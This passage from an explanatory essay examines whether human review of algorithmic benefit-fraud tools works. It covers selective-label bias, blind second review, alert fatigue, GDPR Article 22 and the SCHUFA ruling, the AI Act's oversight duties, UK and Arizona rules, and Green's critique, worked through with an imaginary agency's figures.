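Selective labels can also produce a model that does worse than guessing on unlabelled cases. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which emergency patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The training data included only patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. The researchers scored the models by how often they ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored 74–77% among tested patients and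 38–48% among untested patients, for whom the outcome was instead serious heart problems or death within 30 days.

The likely explanation is how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore predict disease, and a model given only the ECG learns that pattern. The change of outcome probably doesn't explain the poor scores, because models trained on types of heart attack scored 68–71% on the same untested patients.

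A benefits agency could make the same mistake. If staff investigate claims with tidy paperwork only after a tip-off, most of the tidy claims they investigate may turn out to be false, and a model given only the paperwork will learn to associate tidiness with false claims.

Retraining a tool on reviewers' decisions adds the reviewers' bias to it. Suppose 14% of marked claims are invalid among both employees and self-employed people, and reviewers catch 90% of these in each group. But they wrongly stop 10% of employees' valid claims and 30% of self-employed people's. They will then have recorded 21% of employees' marked claims and 38% of self-employed people's as invalid. A tool trained on those records will score self-employed people as nearly twice as risky and mark more of their claims, and the reviewers will keep confirming too many of those marks.

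More data of the same kind will not necessarily correct this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a decision-maker keeps retraining on the cases it accepted, the only ones whose outcomes it sees. The resulting models can be arbitrarily far from the one that retraining on complete data would eventually produce. In simulations, Schubert and colleagues could restore useful predictions by reweighting the tested patients, but only if they knew how all the information used to decide whom to test had affected those decisions. Agencies rarely record that, so carefully checking the answers for a random sample of cases is more practical.

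### Blind second review

A blind second review measures how much the tool's mark influences reviewers. The agency randomly selects some marked claims and hides the mark, the score and any earlier decision from the people who review them. It then compares their decisions with those of reviewers who saw the mark. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) reports using a version of this in its firearms section, where a second examiner does not know what the first one found.

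Suppose reviewers stop 21% of marked claims when they can see the mark and 15% when they can't. With 100 claims in each group, the margin of error on that 6-point difference is about 11 points, so the agency could easily miss the effect. With about 640 claims in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Hiding the mark on 640 of the month's claims takes no extra reviews, because those claims have to be reviewed anyway.

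This comparison shows that the mark changes decisions, but not whether it improves them. To find that out, the agency has to pay for two reviews of the same claim, one with the mark and one without, and ask a senior reviewer to settle disagreements. A low rate of disagreement is poor evidence of accuracy, because two reviewers can make the same mistakes. If each misjudges 10% of claims, they will disagree on about 18% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, and on none if they always make the same ones.

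Seeded claims avoid that problem because the agency already knows the answers. Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers with the tool, reviewers without it, and the tool alone. If the reviewers and the tool use independent evidence, the square of their combined *d*′ should equal the sum of the squares of their separate *d*′ values. Reviewers with a *d*′ of 1.5 and a tool with a *d*′ of 2.0 should therefore reach 2.5 together (2.25 + 4 = 6.25). If they reach only 2.0, the reviewers are adding nothing to the tool's performance. They may be deferring to the tool or relying on the same evidence, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the shortfall can also occur because the tool only marks claims and doesn't score them.

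Repeating the tests would show whether the tool or the reviewers had got worse. Gan and Gan cite an observational study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but their patients or their effort may also have changed.

### A measure of alert fatigue

Tests repeated over time could also help identify alert fatigue, which researchers discuss far more often than they measure. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians and found that only one had an operational definition of fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews covered override rates, but only three covered whether the overrides were appropriate.

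Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after allowing for other causes. They say their proposal still needs testing. The agency could apply it using seeded claims of constant difficulty. If reviewers handled 80% of 300 seeded claims correctly in the first quarter and 65% of 300 a year later, the 15-point fall would have a margin of error of about seven points. With only 100 claims per quarter, the margin would be 12 points, and a fall of five or ten points could go undetected.

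The definition's main weakness is its baseline. People who have dismissed alerts for years may already respond as badly as they ever will, so their results would show no fall. An organisation should measure the baseline when it introduces a new kind of alert, and report the level of appropriate responses as well as any change in it.

### Figures to ask for

An auditor or a claimants' group could ask the agency for the figures below, and for the number of cases behind each.

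| Figure | What the agency's answer might be |
|---|---|
| Precision, from a carefully checked random sample of marked claims | 28 of 200 were invalid (14%, give or take 5 points) |
| Misses, from a random audit of unmarked claims | 2 of 1,000 were invalid, which suggests between about 20 and 680 a month |
| Reviewers' decisions on seeded claims, both invalid and valid | They stopped 90 of 100 invalid claims (give or take 6 points) and 20 of 200 valid ones (10%, give or take 4) |
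| The same results when the tool or the screen was new | They stopped 92 of 100 invalid claims and 18 of 200 valid ones, so no clear change |
| Share of marked claims stopped with the mark visible and with it hidden | 21% and 15%, from 640 claims each (a difference of 6 points, give or take 4) |

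## What the law counts as human review

Claimants could also use the agency's figures in court. If reviewers stop nearly every claim the tool flags, a judge may conclude that the tool makes the decisions, even if a person signs them. The agency would then have to meet the stricter rules for automated decisions.

Laws also differ on when a person has to step in. Some require a person to review an automated decision before it takes effect, which amounts to a hold. Others let the affected person ask for a review afterwards, and some require only that somebody oversee the system as a whole.

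### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A public agency that automates decisions on benefits claims usually needs a law authorising it to do so, because the contract and consent exceptions rarely suit such claims.

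The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the article by having an employee sign every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument when it said that its business partners made the actual decisions. SCHUFA gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them.

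In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that calculating a score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so the remaining question was whether the score affected people significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and producing it was an automated decision even though a bank made the final decision on the loan.

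The court also worried about a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank could not have supplied it because banks generally don't have it.

The court also said that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a benefits agency can break it even if nobody complains. It added that a national law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

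The judgment's reach is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks did with low scores. A score that banks treated as one consideration among several might not qualify. The case also involved three parties, and the court's worry about missing information is weaker when one agency both scores and decides.

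Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the judgment more broadly in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They consider a decision automated if it was decisively based on an earlier automated one, even if the responsible official had real power to decide otherwise. That would cover decisions in many benefits offices, but the court has not yet applied the test to an official who reviews a score inside the same organisation.

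The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider revision of the EU's digital laws. Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, appear to have resisted. Their first draft dropped the change to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament start only after Parliament agrees its own position, The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 therefore still applies as of December 2026.

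### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require each output to be held until a person has checked it.

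Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. They fear that providers will only display a notice. General warnings about AI mistakes have had mixed results in experiments, so a notice may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must take measures that make the bias less likely, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

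Providers can't do this alone. They control the screen and the instructions, but the deployer (the Act's term for the organisation using the system) controls workload, training and targets. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read it as covering the parts of the problem that deployers control.

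The duty would also be hard to enforce. A reviewer who confirmed one wrong mark may have trusted the tool too much, been careless or believed a forged payslip. Proving bias usually requires many decisions, and rerunning them as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. An agency that adds known errors to its review queue would have much better evidence, but claimants could use it against the agency if the results were poor.

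Sometimes the parties disagree about what the right answer was. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the overseer accepts the list. Under the provider's standard, the overseer missed an error. But EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed statistical limits, so the overseer may have been right.

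Article 14 does require a hold for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement where they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a wrong match can do the most harm.

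Under such a rule, a second person would have had to confirm the match that put Angela Lipps in jail. She might still have been jailed, because the Act requires separate checks but does not require the second person to look at different evidence, such as her bank records.

None of Article 14 applies yet. The EU had planned to apply it from August 2026. In June, Parliament voted to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Greek technology magazine InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted the change on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

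When the AI Act's human oversight requirement does apply, meeting it will not settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. An agency could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, and they might still follow the score in almost every case. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the result could still be an automated decision under Article 22. A system can also be covered by Article 22 but not by the AI Act. They think SCHUFA's scoring system probably falls outside the Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI.

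### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, though ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of case.

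The Act also changed the rules for decisions that fail the test. Under the old rule, a significant automated decision was unlawful unless an exception applied. Now an organisation can generally make one if it tells the person about it and lets them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which decisions about disability benefits usually involve.

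The test would probably treat the two British programmes described earlier differently. HMRC's staff made each decision to suspend Child Benefit, but they had so little information besides the travel match that their involvement is hard to call meaningful. HMRC suspended those payments before the new test applied. DWP's employees have more information when they review a Universal Credit advance, and they aren't shown the fraud score, so they can't simply copy it.

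### Doctors and insurance denials in the United States

Several American states have written narrower rules for health insurers. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each claim or prior authorisation request before the insurer can deny it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. That covers software as well as a nurse's summary or a contractor's report.

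The Arizona rule holds only denials for human review, so an insurer can still let software approve treatment. This fits the difference in harm, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can damage a patient's health. But a patient who needs prior authorisation has no treatment while the director's review is pending. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, bars software from denying or delaying care on grounds of medical necessity.

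The word "solely" is again a problem in Arizona's wording, because a director who skims a file and agrees with the software has relied, if only slightly, on something besides its recommendation. "Independent medical judgement" is a stricter standard, but to apply it a regulator would need evidence of how the director reached the decision.

The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What it demands | Position in December 2026 |
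|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision before effect, unless an exception applies; with an exception, review on request | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of the system | Applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | A hold until two people have confirmed the match | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Review on request for most automated decisions | In force |
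| Arizona HB 2175 | A hold on denials until the medical director has reviewed them | In force |

### Twelve assumptions about reviewers

An organisation can formally follow these rules and still have reviewers who cannot do the job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined why in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper lists 12 common assumptions it considers flawed about automated systems and the people who oversee them, but it does not interpret the law.

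The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because the system produced it. This contradicts the assumption closest to the SCHUFA case, that no automated decision has taken place if a person supervises the system. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and to design their oversight accordingly.

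Heavy reliance on a tool is hard to measure because agreement rates, like override rates, are ambiguous. The EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk assessment tool in 95% of cases, but they may have deferred to the tool or reached the same conclusion themselves. A court would learn more from what police did in the cases where the tool was wrong.

Another assumption is that reviewers have the authority to disagree. From 2014 to 2019 Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.

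The EDPS also rejects several assumptions about oversight, including that it can make up for a bad system, that a system will hand over unusual cases to a person by itself, that explanations make people better overseers, and that people and machines naturally compensate for each other's weaknesses.

The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. Employers can easily undermine this commitment. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review,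 partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued rather than their accuracy.

The EDPS describes a European Commission study that supports the same conclusion. In experiments on hiring and lending, 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An agency that wants its reviewers to protect claimants therefore has to make that part of their job.

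### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies and argued that they depend on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly can't do reliably. Green also argued that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt faulty or controversial tools on the grounds that a person will check the results. When a tool does harm, the government and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who often had little power to prevent it.

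Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The imaginary agency shows how a reviewer can legitimise a poor tool. Suppose it had no reviewers and had to treat all 5,750 marked claims alike. Blocking them would stop valid claims at a cost of about £2.5 million a month, while ignoring the tool and paying them would cost £800,000. The agency can justify holding these claims only because somebody reviews them. Reviewers who get 10% of claims wrong reduce the cost to £442,500, which makes the tool look like a good investment.

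But that depends on a figure the agency initially assumed. If its reviewers confirmed 95% of right marks and 30% of wrong ones, reviews and mistakes together would cost about £898,000, which is worse than having no tool. If reviewers still catch about nine in ten invalid claims, the tool breaks even when they confirm roughly a quarter of the wrong marks. Readers in several experiments did worse than that. The agency could pass the break-even point without noticing, while still promising claimants in its policy that a person reviews every marked claim.

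One reply from defenders of human review is that a right of appeal does not depend on an official noticing the mistake. The claimant usually knows that something is wrong and may have evidence that the software and the first reviewer never saw. In HMRC's pilot, about 14% of findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, which supports this argument. But an appeal comes after the payment has stopped, and some people with good cases never appeal. Appeals are a reason to keep people in the process, though not to rely on the person who signs the first decision.

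Accountability is a second reason to keep human reviewers. Claimants can question a named official who has to give reasons, and courts can examine that official. Whether this protects claimants or only supplies someone to blame depends on who bears the legal duty. The GDPR and the AI Act place the main duties on organisations, not individual reviewers. The EDPS adds that an organisation should not use reviewers as scapegoats. If a reviewer misses an alert, the organisation should find out why the alerts were unmanageable before asking why the reviewer failed.

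Johann Laux has proposed "institutionalised distrust", an approach the EDPS also describes. Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using an automated system and publish tests of their oversight. Overseers would serve limited terms and decide collectively, and people could challenge the results in court. The proposal is consistent with most of Green's evidence and resembles Green's remedy more than it contradicts it.

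The third reply is that some reviewers do correct errors, as the Allegheny County call workers and the second readers in Sossavi's mammogram experiment did. Green's claim about what people can do is therefore too general. But the call workers had information from outside the system, and an official with only a score would probably have done worse. These successes justify oversight only where somebody has shown that it works, so Green is still right to ask for evidence.

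Of the laws described here, only the AI Act comes close to requiring evidence that human review improves decisions. If courts accept Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effective", providers and deployers will have to show that their measures work. Article 22 and the British Act require an organisation to involve a person, but not to show that the person improves the decisions.

### The agency's process under these rules

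The imaginary agency treats its claims in four ways under its decision table, and the data protection rules apply to each differently.

| Claims each month | What the agency does | EU, Article 22 | UK, 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 apparent duplicate payments | Software blocks them | Automated, so unlawful without an authorising law | Automated, but generally lawful with review on request |
| 650 with shared bank accounts | Software holds them for up to two days while a reviewer decides | Probably a human decision | Probably meaningful involvement |
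| 4,000 with mismatched earnings | The agency pays while a reviewer decides | Probably a human decision | Probably meaningful involvement |
| 95,250 logged or unmarked | Software pays them | Automated, so unlawful without an authorising law | Automated, but generally lawful with review on request |

The automatic awards in the last row also have a legal effect, even though these claimants get their money, and some may be too low. The agency does not have to review all 95,250 awards in advance, but it must give anyone who disputes the amount a way to reach a person who can change it.

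The blocked duplicates need the same thing, and a telephone line provides it only if the person who answers can reverse the block. A rule like Arizona's would go further and require somebody to review each of the 100 claims before the agency refused it. At 15 minutes a claim, the reviews would take 25 hours a month, which the agency could easily manage.

Holds become riskier as they get longer. The software imposes each hold by itself, so a claimant could argue that the hold is an automated decision, whatever a reviewer decides later. Two days without money is probably not a significant effect for most people. But when the agency fell behind and held every marked claim, the wait reached 27 days. Somebody who misses a rent payment in that time has a much stronger case, and the CJEU's broad reading of "decision" would help. If the agency refused claims whose time limit had expired, those refusals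 would be automated too.

The agency's review screen does well on the first three of the EDPS's conditions. Its warning about the tool's typical mistakes addresses the AI Act's clause on automation bias better than a general notice would. The fourth condition, the reviewers' intentions, depends more on the agency's targets than on the screen.

The agency's best defence in a case like SCHUFA's would be the blind second review. Reviewers who could see the mark stopped 21% of marked claims, which is far from almost all of them. When the agency hid the mark, they stopped 15%. On those figures, about six of every 21 refusals happened because the reviewer had seen the mark. The mark probably determined those refusals, though not most of the agency's decisions, and the agency can't tell which claimants were affected.
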